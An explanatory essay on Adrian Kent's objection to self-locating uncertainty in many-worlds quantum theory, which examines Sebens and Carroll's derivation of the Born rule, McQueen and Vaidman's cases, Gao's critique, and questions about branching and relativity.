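# Adrian Kent's objection to self-locating uncertainty in many-worlds quantum theory

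## What is an observer in many-worlds quantum theory supposed to be uncertain about?

In many-worlds quantum theory, every possible outcome of a measurement occurs, each in its own world. Some defenders of the theory say its probabilities describe the uncertainty of an observer who does not know which of these worlds she is in after the measurement, before she looks at the result. The physicist Adrian Kent (2014) objected in *Does it Make Sense to Speak of Self-Locating Uncertainty* that nobody has shown how the theory yields an observer who has already divided into copies, each with a definite location to be uncertain about.

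A single measurement is enough to introduce the theory. Electrons and many atoms have a property known as spin, and a measurement of spin along the vertical axis has only two possible results, up and down. Physicists write the corresponding states as |↑⟩ and |↓⟩. A particle can also be in a sum of the two, a superposition. If an experimenter, Alice, prepares a particle with its spin pointing sideways, its state is

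(1/√2)|↑⟩ + (1/√2)|↓⟩

The number in front of each term is its amplitude, which is in general a complex number. The Born rule gives the probability of a result as the squared absolute value of its amplitude, so up and down each have probability one half here.

Interference is evidence that the superposition doesn't just represent Alice's ignorance about whether the particle was up or down all along. The philosopher of physics David Wallace (2026) explains why in *The Case for the Everett Multiverse*, using the two-slit experiment, in which physicists fire atoms at a barrier with two slits and note where they land on a screen behind it. The state at a point on the screen is a sum ψ₁ + ψ₂, with one term for each slit, and the probability of an atom landing there is |ψ₁ + ψ₂|². This expands to |ψ₁|² + |ψ₂|² plus a cross term containing both ψ₁ and ψ₂. If the state merely expressed ignorance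 about which slit the atom took, the two probabilities would add up with no cross term, but laboratory experiments show that there is one.

An isolated quantum system evolves by the Schrödinger equation, which is deterministic and linear. Linearity means that a sum of two states evolves into the sum of what each would have become alone. A measuring device that meets |↑⟩ ends up displaying "up", and one that meets |↓⟩ ends up displaying "down", so a device that meets Alice's particle, which is in a superposition of |↑⟩ and |↓⟩, ends up in a superposition of the two displays. When Alice looks, she ends up in a superposition of having seen "up" and having seen "down". Textbooks avoid this conclusion by adding a postulate, collapse, on which the state jumps at random to one of its terms when someone makes a measurement. In 1957 the physicist Hugh Everett proposed dropping this postulate. In his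 interpretation, the final state contains two observers, each of whom has had an ordinary, definite experience.

Decoherence explains why the two observers never notice each other. The measurement result leaves traces in the air, the light and the walls of the laboratory, so the environment ends in one state, E₁, where the device displays "up" and in a quite different state, E₂, where it displays "down". The reduced density matrix describes Alice, her device and her particle, with everything else averaged out. For this measurement, it has two entries of one half, one for up and one for down, and two more that represent the interference between them. Averaging multiplies the interference entries by the overlap between E₁ and E₂, which is practically zero because the result leaves so many traces. The two remaining components each evolve as if the other did not exist. Each is called a branch,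 and from within it looks like an ordinary world. A branch's weight is the squared absolute value of its amplitude.

Nothing happens by chance in many-worlds quantum theory, so it is unclear what an experimenter's probabilities could measure. McQueen and Vaidman (2018), in *In defence of the self-location uncertainty account of probability*, compare her position under three theories. If collapse is real, the probability of "up" is the chance that nature will select it. In Bohmian mechanics, where particles have exact positions that nobody fully knows, the probability measures ignorance of those positions. Neither interpretation is available to a many-worlds experimenter. She may know the complete quantum state and the law by which it evolves, and so know that one of her successors will see "up" and another "down". She also can't be uncertain about which of them she will become, since she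 does not become just one of them. Philosophers call this lack of anything to be uncertain about the incoherence problem. It arises before any question about why the probabilities should have the values that the Born rule gives them. The problem matters, as Kent points out, because physicists accept quantum theory on the strength of its quantitative probabilistic predictions. They would not have accepted a theory that predicted only that every outcome happens somewhere.

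### Uncertainty after the measurement

The physicist Lev Vaidman proposed locating the uncertainty after the measurement. He introduced the proposal in a 1990 preprint, *About Schizophrenic Experiences of The Neutron*, whose published version appeared in 1998. He retells its best-known case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Many-Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics* (2002, last revised June 2026). An experimenter takes a sleeping pill before a measurement with two outcomes, A and B. While she sleeps, assistants carry her to room A if the outcome is A and to room B if it is B. When she wakes, somebody asks her which room she is in before she opens her eyes. In each branch, the question has a correct answer that she does not know but could learn by opening her eyes.

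The observer may know the quantum state of the whole universe, and so know that it contains a sleeper in each room, and still not know which of the two she is. Philosophers call this self-locating uncertainty. A traveller with a perfect map can likewise fail to know where on the map she is. In a 1996 version of *On Schizophrenic Experiences of the Neutron*, Vaidman imagines a neutron with a mind, which falls asleep on its way to a device that sends it towards two detectors and wakes up inside one of them. The neutron can ask where it is. The physicists outside cannot share its ignorance, because they can identify "the neutron" only by its location, and "the neutron in the first detector" is certainly in the first detector.

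Vaidman postulated, rather than derived, that one's credence, or degree of belief, in being in a given world should be proportional to the world's weight, which Vaidman calls its measure of existence. In a later paper, *Probability and the Many Worlds Interpretation of Quantum Theory*, Vaidman states that this probability has no direct meaning for the person about to fall asleep, because there is nothing that person doesn't know. It gets its meaning from the two successors, who wake up with the same information and therefore the same credence in "I am in this world".

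Vaidman thought the sleeping pill hardly necessary, because a typical experiment produces macroscopically different states before anyone is aware of the result. Sebens and Carroll (2015) estimate the timescales in *Self-Locating Uncertainty and the Origin of Probability in Everettian Quantum Mechanics*. A measuring device at room temperature decoheres in less than 10⁻²⁰ seconds, while a brain takes tens of milliseconds to process a thought, at least 10¹⁸ times as long. Looking at the quantum system directly does not remove the delay, since the observer's eyeballs decohere about as fast as the device would. So, on their account, every real measurement includes a pre-observation period, in which the world has branched but the observer has not yet registered the result.

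Wallace objected in 2006 that such an interval is too short for anyone to be uncertain in. Sebens and Carroll grant that the observer may have no time to think, but reply that there is still a credence she ought to have had, which she can work out afterwards. That seems a fair answer to an objection about lack of time, since we often ask what someone should have believed at a moment when she was not deliberating. But the existence of the uncertainty then depends entirely on whether, during the interval, there is a subject with a location to be right or wrong about.

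Their model of the interval comes from a shorter companion paper, Carroll and Sebens (2013), *Many Worlds, the Born Rule, and Self-Locating Uncertainty*. It has four parts: the particle, an apparatus A, the environment ω and the observer O. A subscript zero marks a state that does not yet carry any trace of the result. The amplitudes are equal and are left out.

(1) |O₀⟩ (|↑⟩ + |↓⟩) |A₀⟩ |ω₀⟩

(2) |O₀⟩ (|↑⟩|A↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩) |ω₀⟩

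(3) |O₀⟩ (|↑⟩|A↑⟩|ω↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩|ω↓⟩)

(4) |O₀⟩|↑⟩|A↑⟩|ω↑⟩ + |O₀⟩|↓⟩|A↓⟩|ω↓⟩

Between (1) and (2) the apparatus interacts with the particle, and between (2) and (3) the environment interacts with both, which is decoherence. The step from (3) to (4) is algebra, like rewriting a(b + c) as ab + ac, and not a physical process. The observer's state is |O₀⟩ throughout, since nothing has reached her. Carroll and Sebens describe (4) as a situation with two copies of her, one in each branch, neither knowing which branch she is in. Kent presses them on whether |O₀⟩, which occurs once in (3) and twice in (4), stands for one observer or two.

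### From an irrelevant environment to the Born rule

Sebens and Carroll go beyond Vaidman's postulate and try to prove that the two copies, if we grant for now that they exist, must set their credences by the Born rule. Their proof rests on one assumption, the epistemic separability principle (ESP). According to this principle, when several observers have identical experiences, an observer's credence about which of them she is should not depend on the state of the environment. In Carroll and Sebens' example, Alice measures a spin in her laboratory, and her credence in "up" should not depend on what another spin is doing on a planet in the Andromeda galaxy.

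In quantum theory the reduced density matrix is the standard description of a part of the universe considered without its environment, so the principle takes this form:

P(result | Ψ) = P(result | ρ)

Here Ψ is the quantum state of the universe and ρ is the reduced density matrix of the observer and her detector. If two universes have the same ρ, the observer should have the same credences in both, however much the universes differ elsewhere.

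The proof for two equal branches compares two such universes. Alice measures the sideways particle, and a first display shows the result, up or down. A second display shows a playing-card suit. In the first universe a computer has wired it to show a heart for "up" and a diamond for "down", and in the second universe the wiring is the other way round. Alice has not looked at anything, so her state is |R⟩, for "ready", in every branch:

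Ψ₁ = (1/√2)|R⟩|↑⟩|♥⟩|E₁⟩ + (1/√2)|R⟩|↓⟩|♦⟩|E₂⟩

Ψ₂ = (1/√2)|R⟩|↑⟩|♦⟩|E₃⟩ + (1/√2)|R⟩|↓⟩|♥⟩|E₄⟩

The argument of Sebens and Carroll then runs in four steps.

1. Treat the second display as part of the environment. Alice and the first display have the same reduced density matrix in both universes, half "up" and half "down". By ESP, P(↓|Ψ₁) = P(↓|Ψ₂).
2. Treat the first display as part of the environment instead. Alice and the second display also have the same reduced density matrix in both universes, half heart and half diamond. By ESP, P(♥|Ψ₁) = P(♥|Ψ₂).
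3. In Ψ₁ the heart branch simply is the "up" branch, so P(↑|Ψ₁) = P(♥|Ψ₁). In Ψ₂ it is the "down" branch, so P(↓|Ψ₂) = P(♥|Ψ₂).
4. Join these together: P(↑|Ψ₁) = P(♥|Ψ₁) = P(♥|Ψ₂) = P(↓|Ψ₂) = P(↓|Ψ₁). "Up" and "down" are equally probable in Ψ₁, and as there is no third possibility, each has probability one half.

The second display is needed only for the proof. Since only ρ matters, the result holds for any measurement with that reduced density matrix, whether or not there is a screen showing hearts. The proof does require equal amplitudes. If "up" had carried two thirds of the weight, the heart would have had weight two thirds in the first universe and one third in the second, and step 2 would have failed.

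For that unequal case, Carroll and Sebens use further displays to divide the heavier branch, "up", in two, giving three branches of weight one third each. In one arrangement of the displays, "down", a diamond on the second display and a spade on the third all pick out the same branch, but in another they pick out three different branches. ESP requires each of these outcomes to have the same probability in both arrangements, so the three branches have equal probability, and "up", which contains two of them, has probability two thirds. The same method works whenever the weights are in a ratio of whole numbers. Such ratios can approximate any other as closely as one likes, and Carroll and Sebens think it reasonable to extend the rule to the rest.

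The derivation is short and mathematically correct, and Sebens and Carroll acknowledge a closely related argument in earlier work by the physicist Wojciech Zurek. Its weight as an argument depends on ESP, which they call well motivated but not beyond doubt, and they call the derivation provisional. The argument may also be circular, because physicists ordinarily use the Born rule to justify reduced density matrices and the mathematical operations behind them. Sebens and Carroll answer that the geometry of quantum states is part of the theory from the outset, and that they derive its connection with probability.

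Kent asks what event P(↑|Ψ₁) is the probability of, without disputing its derivation. The event must be that the first display shows "up" in *my* branch, because it is certain to show "up" in some branch. The proof therefore requires a fact, before I have looked, about which branch is mine. It cannot establish that fact, because every line already assumes there is one.

### Betting before the measurement

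Even if the observer does have these credences in the pre-observation period, people mostly use probabilities to decide what to do before a measurement. Vaidman, Sebens and Carroll all accept that a well-informed Alice is certain at that point of everything that will happen. Some many-worlds theorists disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes proposals by the philosophers Simon Saunders and Alastair Wilson on which worlds that are exactly alike before the measurement are already distinct, so Alice is in only one of them and can wonder which. Sebens and Carroll try to do without uncertainty before the measurement.

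Sebens and Carroll adapt an argument by Paul Tappenden, using a bet to connect Alice's decision before the measurement with her successors' uncertainty after it. Before the measurement, somebody offers Alice a bet that costs 20 dollars and pays 50 dollars if the result is "down". Once the world has branched, each of her successors gives "down" a credence of one half. Each therefore sees an even chance of being 30 dollars up or 20 dollars down, an expected gain of 5 dollars, and wishes that Alice had accepted. Alice can foresee this, so she should accept, just as she would if only one outcome were going to occur and "down" had probability one half. She is deciding how to distribute money among her successors, rather than gambling in the usual sense, because she knows exactly what will come of her choice.

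Sebens and Carroll acknowledge three gaps in this argument. First, it needs a principle that one's present choices should match the later preferences of one's successors, and under the versions in the literature, some people who seem perfectly rational count as irrational. Second, it needs successors who care only about their own branch. If they care instead about the average wealth of all Alice's successors, the bet can look bad even though its terms haven't changed. This happens if a colleague makes a second measurement in the "up" branch alone, splitting it in two. Two successors then lose and one wins, so the average goes from a gain of 5 dollars to a loss of more than 3. Third, the argument does not directly apply if observation ever coincides with branching. For that case, Sebens and Carroll shrink the interval between the two towards zero and remark that it would be odd if the right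 choice changed at the limit.

Some philosophers think the strategy fails at a more basic level. Peter Lewis, in *Uncertainty and probability for branching selves*, argues that the uncertainty to which many-worlds theorists appeal is either spurious or "in the wrong place" to yield predictions. Someone who does not know what has happened may still know what will happen, and decisions depend on the latter. David Albert, a philosopher of physics, makes the same complaint when he says that the uncertainty "comes too late in the game".

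McQueen and Vaidman reply that both critics are looking for something they never claimed to provide. They deny Albert's assumption that if the successors are uncertain, the experimenter before them must have been uncertain too. On their view, the numbers for her measure how much she cares about each of her successors. They offer two reasons why she might care in proportion to branch weight. The first is that her successors, who collect the winnings, will want her to have bet that way. The second is that a successor with a greater measure of existence in some sense exists more, which may be a reason to care about that successor more.

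This answers the objection that the numbers have no use before the measurement. But the first reason works only if the successors really are uncertain before they observe the outcome, so it fails if Kent is right. The second doesn't depend on uncertainty and would survive, but it would then have to explain on its own why a squared amplitude should govern anyone's concern, and self-location would no longer play any part in the account.

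Timing is less of a problem when probability is used to test theories. To tell whether her data support quantum theory, an experimenter has to judge how probable the result was under each rival theory, and Sebens and Carroll point out that she need only be able to do this immediately before she looks. Tappenden (2009), in *Evidence and Uncertainty in Everett's Multiverse*, likewise treats uncertainty between measurement and observation as essential to both confirmation and decision. If they are right, the uncertainty, provided it occurs at all, comes early enough for testing, which is the use of probability that matters most to whether anyone should believe the theory.

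Many-worlds theorists still rely on self-locating uncertainty. In August 2026 Wallace described it as "ubiquitous" in a quantum universe, where nearly all our beliefs outside fundamental physics are beliefs about our place in a branching reality. Vaidman (2025), in *Probability of self-location in the framework of the many-worlds interpretation*, defends it against Albert's doubts about its consistency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concedes, however, that using it to solve the probability problem is "highly controversial". *Against Many Worlds* (July 2026) concludes that there is no viable way to derive probabilities in the theory, and that the same is likely true of self-locating probabilities in cosmology and in anthropic arguments, which reason from the fact of one's own existence as an observer.

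## Before she learns the result, is there one observer or two?

Kent submitted his seven-page paper to *Foundations of Physics* in August 2014, and the journal published it online that December and in print in 2015. He replies only to Sebens and Carroll and does not directly address Vaidman's earlier papers. He sets aside Sebens and Carroll's derivation of the Born rule, except to point out that it fails if there are no probabilities for it to apply to. He says he has no logical proof that ideas of this kind can never work, but he thinks the problems he raises are probably enough to defeat this one.

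Gao (2026), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Exist in a Branching Universe?*, credits Kent with the argument that self-locating uncertainty conflates first-person and third-person perspectives. Kent does not make that argument in his paper. He mostly asks what Sebens and Carroll's equations describe, beginning with whether they describe two observers.

### One symbol or two

Carroll and Sebens count two observers in the pre-observation period, when the state of the observer O, the particle, the apparatus A and the environment ω has two equivalent forms:

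|O₀⟩ (|↑⟩|A↑⟩|ω↑⟩ + |↓⟩|A↓⟩|ω↓⟩) = |O₀⟩|↑⟩|A↑⟩|ω↑⟩ + |O₀⟩|↓⟩|A↓⟩|ω↓⟩

Kent agrees that the expression on the right contains two copies of the symbol |O₀⟩, but the equal expression on the left contains only one. The number of copies is therefore a fact about "ink on paper" and doesn't by itself show how many observers there are. He suggests a reading he finds simpler and more natural, in which there is one observer, who has not interacted with the particle, the apparatus or the environment and has no uncertainty about her branch or anything else. He asks whether this reading has a logical flaw and, if not, what justifies Sebens and Carroll in rejecting it.

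The algebra can't settle whether there is one observer or two. Before the measurement, the observer and the particle are in the state |O₀⟩(|↑⟩ + |↓⟩), which equals |O₀⟩|↑⟩ + |O₀⟩|↓⟩, yet Sebens and Carroll do not conclude that there are already two observers. If there are two afterwards, it must be because of decoherence. But in this model decoherence has so far changed only the apparatus and the environment, and has left the observer unchanged.

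Kent therefore asks for a "principled general account" that starts from the universal wave function and derives what exists, including at least observers and branches. For Sebens and Carroll's purposes, the account must also imply that observers split before they see the outcome, and that each copy is already on a definite branch but uncertain which one. Of the theories Kent thinks might be adapted to do this, the most familiar is David Albert and Barry Loewer's many-minds interpretation, which adds minds to the physical state. He says that essentially everyone, including Albert and Loewer, finds it unsatisfactory.

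Kent complains that Sebens and Carroll give no basis for their assertions. But the May 2015 version of their longer paper, which cites Kent's note, gives an argument for the second copy. They distinguish two attitudes to branching. On local branching, Alice splits only when her own reduced density matrix divides into distinguishable alternatives, which happens as she learns the result. On global branching, the entire world splits whenever the wave function branches anywhere, along with every object and person in it. Sebens and Carroll adopt global branching, so they count two Alices before she looks.

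Their main reason is that local branching depends on how we divide the universe into parts. They imagine a very small piece of a detector that stays in the same state whatever the detector displays. If we count it as part of the detector, it has split in two, but if we count it as a separate system, it has not. They think it silly that the answer should depend on this, and call local branching "needlessly arbitrary". They add that it makes sense to distinguish the two Alices already, because the two will later evolve differently and independently.

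Neither reason seems strong enough. Someone who favours local branching can say that the detector has split and the small piece has not, just as a town can grow while its church stays the same size. Both statements remain true however we group the parts. Alice's different futures also don't show that there are two of her now, because she had two different futures before the measurement too, when Sebens and Carroll count only one Alice.

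Global branching also implies that people on Earth split all the time, without noticing, because of quantum events in the Andromeda galaxy. Sebens and Carroll accept this as unintuitive but "empirically benign", since nothing that happens there alters the reduced density matrix of an observer here. Gao (2025), in *Global Branching and Everettian Probability*, finds a further problem when two distant observers share a pair of entangled particles. Global branching then gives the distant observer, Bob, a pure local state without the amplitudes that Born-rule probabilities require. In their conclusion, Sebens and Carroll list a fuller defence of global branching as future work.

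### The professor's notebook

Sebens and Carroll name Vaidman as an advocate of global branching. But McQueen and Vaidman reject it, and they "agree with Kent" about the state above, which they think contains one observer. They still think self-locating uncertainty can occur, because other experiments produce two observers. To distinguish the cases, they imagine a physics professor who asks a student to measure a particle's spin, write the result in a notebook and leave it closed on the professor's table. The particle's state gives "up" a weight of one third and "down" two thirds.

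Suppose the student places the notebook exactly parallel to the edge of the table, whatever the result. When the professor comes in, the state is

√(1/3) |↑⟩|parallel, "↑" inside⟩|sees parallel⟩ + √(2/3) |↓⟩|parallel, "↓" inside⟩|sees parallel⟩

There are two worlds here, because the ink marks differ. The professor's state is the same in both, so McQueen and Vaidman conclude that she is one person who belongs to both and that it is meaningless for her to ask which one she is in. They call this *absent* self-location uncertainty. They note that if worlds were instead defined relative to an observer, as in Everett's approach, there would be only one world for her until she opened the notebook. She would have nothing to be uncertain about on that definition either.

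Now suppose that the student leaves the notebook parallel to the edge for "up" and at an angle for "down". One of the professor's successors sees a straight notebook and the other sees a crooked one, so the professor has split. If the successors don't know the student's code, neither can tell what is written inside. This uncertainty is *tainted*, because it comes from ignorance of a physical fact and would disappear if they knew the quantum state. It is also very common. A reader who has learned how an experiment was set up but has not reached the results is usually in this position. McQueen and Vaidman think the Born rule applies to her credences.

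*Clean* uncertainty requires a more elaborate setup. The student places the notebook parallel to the edge whatever the result, but if the result is "down", the student also gently rotates the whole building with the professor inside. Her body then points in different directions in the two worlds, so there are two of her, and both see exactly the same thing. Even if they knew the complete quantum state, neither could work out which of the two she was. The sleeping-pill case is also an example of clean uncertainty, with two rooms instead of two orientations.

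### A dilemma for the proof

In Sebens and Carroll's proof of the Born rule, Alice is in the same "ready" state, |R⟩, on every branch. By McQueen and Vaidman's standard her uncertainty is therefore absent, and the proof assigns probabilities where there are none. The obvious repair is to let her split, by replacing |R⟩ with two states, |R↑⟩ and |R↓⟩, that differ physically although she has not yet read either display. The two universes that the proof compares then become

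Ψ₁′ = (1/√2)|R↑⟩|↑⟩|♥⟩|E₁⟩ + (1/√2)|R↓⟩|↓⟩|♦⟩|E₂⟩

Ψ₂′ = (1/√2)|R↑⟩|↑⟩|♦⟩|E₃⟩ + (1/√2)|R↓⟩|↓⟩|♥⟩|E₄⟩

The proof needs two matches between these universes. Alice and the first display must have the same reduced density matrix in both, and so must Alice and the second display. Each of the matrices contains two combinations, with a weight of one half each:

| | In Ψ₁′ | In Ψ₂′ |
|---|---|---|
| Alice and the first display | R↑ with ↑, R↓ with ↓ | R↑ with ↑, R↓ with ↓ |
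| Alice and the second display | R↑ with ♥, R↓ with ♦ | R↑ with ♦, R↓ with ♥ |

For the first display the matrices agree, so ESP still makes "down" equally probable in the two universes. For the second display they differ, so ESP gives no reason to think a heart equally probable in both, and the proof cannot continue. If Alice's state depended on the second display instead, the matrices would agree for that display but differ for the first, because the computer pairs the displays in opposite ways in the two universes and her state can match only one of them. So Alice must not have split for the universes to share the matrix that the proof needs, but then she has nothing to be uncertain about.

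Sebens and Carroll could reply that any real Alice splits before she knows the result, because her eyes decohere first. McQueen and Vaidman answer that we naturally identify a person with her cognitive system, not her eyes, so there is still one Alice while only her eyes differ between the branches. If we count her eyes as part of her, her state differs between the branches and the second match fails as before.

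Both matches would hold again if we counted Alice's eyes as part of her when asking how many Alices there are, but as part of the environment when applying ESP, because the rest of her, the part that thinks, is in the same state throughout. But this draws the boundary of the observer in two places within a single argument. That is a particular problem for Sebens and Carroll, who rejected local branching because it makes the number of copies depend on where we draw such boundaries.

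Global branching avoids the dilemma because it allows two Alices in the same physical state. McQueen and Vaidman call it ad hoc and say it has no independent motivation. That is a little unfair, given the argument about the piece of the detector, but that argument is too weak to support the proof by itself. They also see the removal of nonlocality as part of the spirit of many-worlds theory, and global branching brings a kind of nonlocality back by letting remote events split people on Earth. And they ask why we should believe that an observer's credences are independent of her environment if arbitrarily distant events can turn her into several observers. Gao (2025), in *Can Self-Locating Uncertainty Ground the Born Rule?*, raises a similar dilemma for McQueen and Vaidman's own derivation, which Gao thinks also relies on both a split observer and a matrix that only an unsplit observer would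 have.

### What makes two observers

Vaidman returned to the question in 2025, using a story of Albert's about Captain Kirk from *Star Trek*. A faulty transporter produces two Kirks, one dressed in blue and the other in green, both with their eyes closed. This version involves no quantum theory, and the two bodies must be in different places. Vaidman thinks each Kirk can have a credence of one half that he is wearing blue, and uses a bet to give this credence a practical meaning. Each Kirk privately picks a colour and is willing to pay fifty cents for a game that returns a dollar if he is wearing it. The choice has to be private because someone who could see the outfits might otherwise offer each Kirk only the bet he would lose.

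In the quantum version, a spin measurement determines the colour, and Kirk arrives at the same spot whatever the result. Albert describes this Kirk too as wondering which of the Kirks he is. Vaidman thinks there is only one Kirk, whose outfit is in a superposition of blue and green. He would still count one Kirk if decoherence had entangled many molecules in Kirk's brain with the colour, as long as Kirk's present awareness did not depend on them. He counts two agents only if a local physical interaction could reveal a difference between them before they open their eyes. Measuring the colour of the clothes is not enough, because that gives a probability for the outfits, not the Kirks. If the transporter instead sends Kirk to the left in green or to the right in blue, there are two Kirks, and each can ask where he is.

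Two referees of Vaidman's paper wondered why location has this special role. One imagined mosquitoes that are attracted to blue, so that a Kirk in blue hears buzzing and a Kirk in green hears nothing. There would then be two Kirks in one place, and neither could tell his colour unless he knew about the mosquitoes. Vaidman accepts that there are two, but calls their uncertainty tainted because it rests on ignorance of a biological fact. So observers can differ without being in different places. Location matters because two observers in different places can have the same experience, and so be uncertain in a way that knowing the quantum state would not remove.

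Tappenden (2017), in *Objective Probability and the Mind-Body Relation*, disagrees about this case. He proposes that separate brains with the same structure share a single mind, however far apart they are. He acknowledges how this sounds by quoting a dialogue by Leibniz in which a speaker considers treating two people in similar, distant worlds as one person, and calls it a "manifest absurdity". Replying to Kent, he grants that the formalism lets us say either that Alice's body splits or that it evolves into a superposition. In his view, Alice remains one subject either way, and is not uncertain, until the branches differ in something she senses or thinks. To make her uncertain, Tappenden has a bell ring in the "up" branch and a whistle blow in the "down" branch, without her knowing which sound goes with which result.

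By McQueen and Vaidman's definition, the bell and the whistle produce tainted uncertainty. Tappenden's view rules out clean uncertainty, because two sleepers who wake in identical rooms with identical thoughts would be one person, present in both. Vaidman objects that there is no fact about which outfit such a person is wearing, so he has nothing to bet on. Tappenden could reply that the mind divides once the two bodies learn different things, and that from then on there is a fact about what each successor is wearing. Tappenden and Vaidman accept the same wave function but count different numbers of people in it, and quantum theory doesn't settle which count is right. This supports Kent's point that the number of observers has to come from a further account of what an observer is.

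### Can anyone be in a branch without knowing it?

Gao argues, in the April 2026 paper, that no physical system in many-worlds theory could have self-locating uncertainty. Someone who is uncertain about her branch must be in a particular branch, which Gao thinks requires her physical state to carry a record of the outcome. She must also not know the outcome. Gao argues that she could meet both conditions only if we divided her into a memory module, which holds the record, and a decision module, which has the beliefs. The memory module is in a branch, but it has no beliefs and so cannot be uncertain. The decision module has beliefs, but it is in the same state in every branch, so there is no fact about which branch it is in. In Gao's view, combining the modules doesn't help, because if they interact, the decision module learns the outcome, and if they don't, they are two systems and not one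 agent.

The sleeping-pill case looks like a counterexample. One sleeper wakes in room A and the other in room B, and neither needs a hidden memory of the result, because her location marks her branch. The part of her brain that has beliefs is also in the room, and its physical state includes its position, so that state differs between the branches. This difference is enough to place her in one branch, but she can't tell which, because her eyes are closed and the rooms are alike inside.

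Gao considers the suggestion that an observer's surroundings might fix her branch, and replies that the observer and her surroundings together would then know which branch they were in. But containing information is different from knowing it. A passenger who wakes on a night train is at a definite point on the line, but she may have no idea where, even though the train and its surroundings contain plenty of information about it. Gao replies that branch membership is special because it makes an observer the particular copy she is. But that doesn't mean she knows which branch she is in. Her genes also help to make her who she is, and she can be ignorant of most of them.

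Gao also argues that she could not be ignorant even temporarily, because a record she has not yet read already gives her knowledge, or at least "the potential for knowledge". But someone who only has the potential to know something does not know it yet. The sleeper's uncertainty has to last only until she opens her eyes, and she is still a single agent while she has yet to learn a fact about herself. Gao's argument works better against the state that Kent questioned, in which the observer's beliefs, body and position are the same in both branches, so nothing about her places her in one branch rather than the other.

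Even if the sleepers are uncertain, few experiments resemble theirs. Vaidman once thought the sleeping pill hardly necessary, but he now concedes that most experiments do not create macroscopically different agents who are still ignorant of the result, and that his postulate about self-location does not formally yield the Born rule for these experiments. He extends the rule to them by arguing that blindfolding observers is unlikely to affect their statistics, in particular because such an effect could allow signals faster than light. That is a good reason to expect the same frequencies with and without a blindfold. But if an observer has not yet split, the argument does not give her anything to be uncertain about. For her, the Born rule describes what someone else, who had been blindfolded or drugged and moved, would have been right to believe.

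## Can she be uncertain about her branch if branches have no exact boundaries?

A person can be uncertain which branch she is in only if there is a fact about which one she is in. This is true even if she has plainly split, like the sleepers in rooms A and B. Kent doubts that there are such facts in many-worlds theory, because most of its defenders think that what counts as a branch depends partly on how we describe the world.

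Decoherence does not give branches exact boundaries. As *On Time in Quantum Physics* (2014) points out, it provides no absolute criterion for dividing a system from its environment or for deciding when interference is small enough to ignore. Interactions that resemble measurements happen throughout space and time, and physicists must choose which to write as separate terms of the wave function. Sebens and Carroll accept that there is "a subjective element" in this and compare it to coarse-graining in statistical mechanics, where a physicist decides how finely to describe a gas. But the observer is supposed to be uncertain about an objective fact, whether she is on the "up" branch or the "down" branch. Kent asks how this can be a fact about reality if the branches depend on a choice that physicists could have made in many incompatible ways.

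Sebens and Carroll rely on weights, which are much less sensitive to this choice than the number of branches is. In one of their examples, Alice's device measures a sideways spin, and a second device measures another sideways spin only if the first result is "up". After the first measurement there are two branches, with weights of one half each. After the second there are three, with weights of one quarter, one quarter and one half. "Up" has gone from one branch out of two to two branches out of three, but its total weight is still one half. That weight also stays the same if we count every collision between air molecules as a further branching. The total weight of the "up" branches therefore has a definite value, at least to a very good approximation, even though their number may not.

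This answers part of the objection. A climber lost in fog can wonder which side of a ridge she is on, even if there is no fact about how many hills the ridge contains. Similarly, Alice's uncertainty requires a fact about "up" or "down", but not about the number of branches. There must still be some reason to set aside divisions of the wave function that don't separate "up" from "down". Wallace uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's criterion, quoted by Lu in *Personal Identity and Uncertainty in the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, that a pattern is real if theories that include it are useful for explaining and predicting. Ordinary branches meet this criterion and those divisions don't, although Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) note in *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics* that this way of deciding what exists remains philosophically controversial.

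But stable weights give the probability of being in a branch only once there is a fact about which branch someone is in, and they don't supply that fact. The professor whose notebook lay parallel to the table belonged to two branches, with weights of one third and two thirds. Her weights were as stable as anyone's, but on McQueen and Vaidman's view she was in both branches.

### When does she split?

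If branching is global, a measurement in the Andromeda galaxy splits everyone on Earth at once. But in relativity, what counts as "at once" depends on the frame of reference. Andromeda is about 2.5 million light years away, and two people who walk past each other in the street can disagree by about a week over what is happening there now. Kent asks whose frame determines when an observer splits. Choosing one would break the symmetry between frames that relativity requires, and whichever we chose, the measurement would split people long before light from it could reach them. *Reformulating Bell's Theorem* (2020) likewise concludes that global branching violates local causality in any frame, since Alice makes a distant Bob branch instantaneously.

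Sebens and Carroll suggest that the number of copies of an observer depends on the reference frame but the probabilities do not, because her reduced density matrix is the same in every frame. This protects the theory's predictions, but it makes the uncertainty itself depend on the frame. Suppose Alice, on Earth, is thinking about a spin measurement in Andromeda. In one frame the measurement has already happened, so there are two Alices and each can wonder which one she is. In another it hasn't happened yet, so there is only one Alice, and she has no uncertainty of this kind for the probability of "up" to describe.

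A defender could reply that global branching is a "pseudo-process", a change that seems to occur but has no causal mechanism behind it. *Restoring Locality* (2026) attributes this view to the philosopher Alyssa Ney. Similarly, a woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, however far away he is, and no signal has to reach her. This removes the faster-than-light influence, but becoming a widow does not create a second woman. If the split is only a change in how we describe an unaffected Alice, it is hard to see how it could give her anything new to be ignorant of. Treating global branching as a pseudo-process therefore weakens McQueen and Vaidman's charge that it is non-local but strengthens their charge that it is ad hoc.

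If branching is local, an observer splits when the effects of the measurement reach her and change her state. These effects can be ordinary light, sound and collisions, rather than the "mysterious" influence that Kent says would have to spread outwards at the speed of light. *Restoring Locality* describes branching as happening in bubbles that grow no faster than light. In *Everettian Branching in the World and of the World*, Blackshaw, Huggett and Ladyman (2024) use a simple model of a system and its environment to argue that branching is compatible with relativity, even for entangled particles.

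Others are less sure about entangled particles. Suppose Alice and Bob are far apart and share a pair of particles whose spins always come out opposite. Each measures one particle and splits locally. The Alice who sees "up" shares a world with the Bob who sees "down", though no signal has had time to match them. Many-worlds theorists usually answer that the pair has a joint state that does not reduce to a separate state for each particle, and that this involves no faster-than-light influence. Norsen (2026), in *Snakes on a Hyper-Plane*, questions this by imagining a snake with a property that belongs only to the whole animal, not to any of its parts. If stepping on the tail changes that property immediately, the effect lies partly inside and partly outside the region that light from the tail could have reached, and the usual definitions of locality don't settle whether relativity permits it.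 *Realism and the Inequivalence of the Two Quantum Pictures* (2025) argues that Wallace's version of local branching is not local. It recommends a different mathematical description, in which Alice's and Bob's branches join only when the two compare results.

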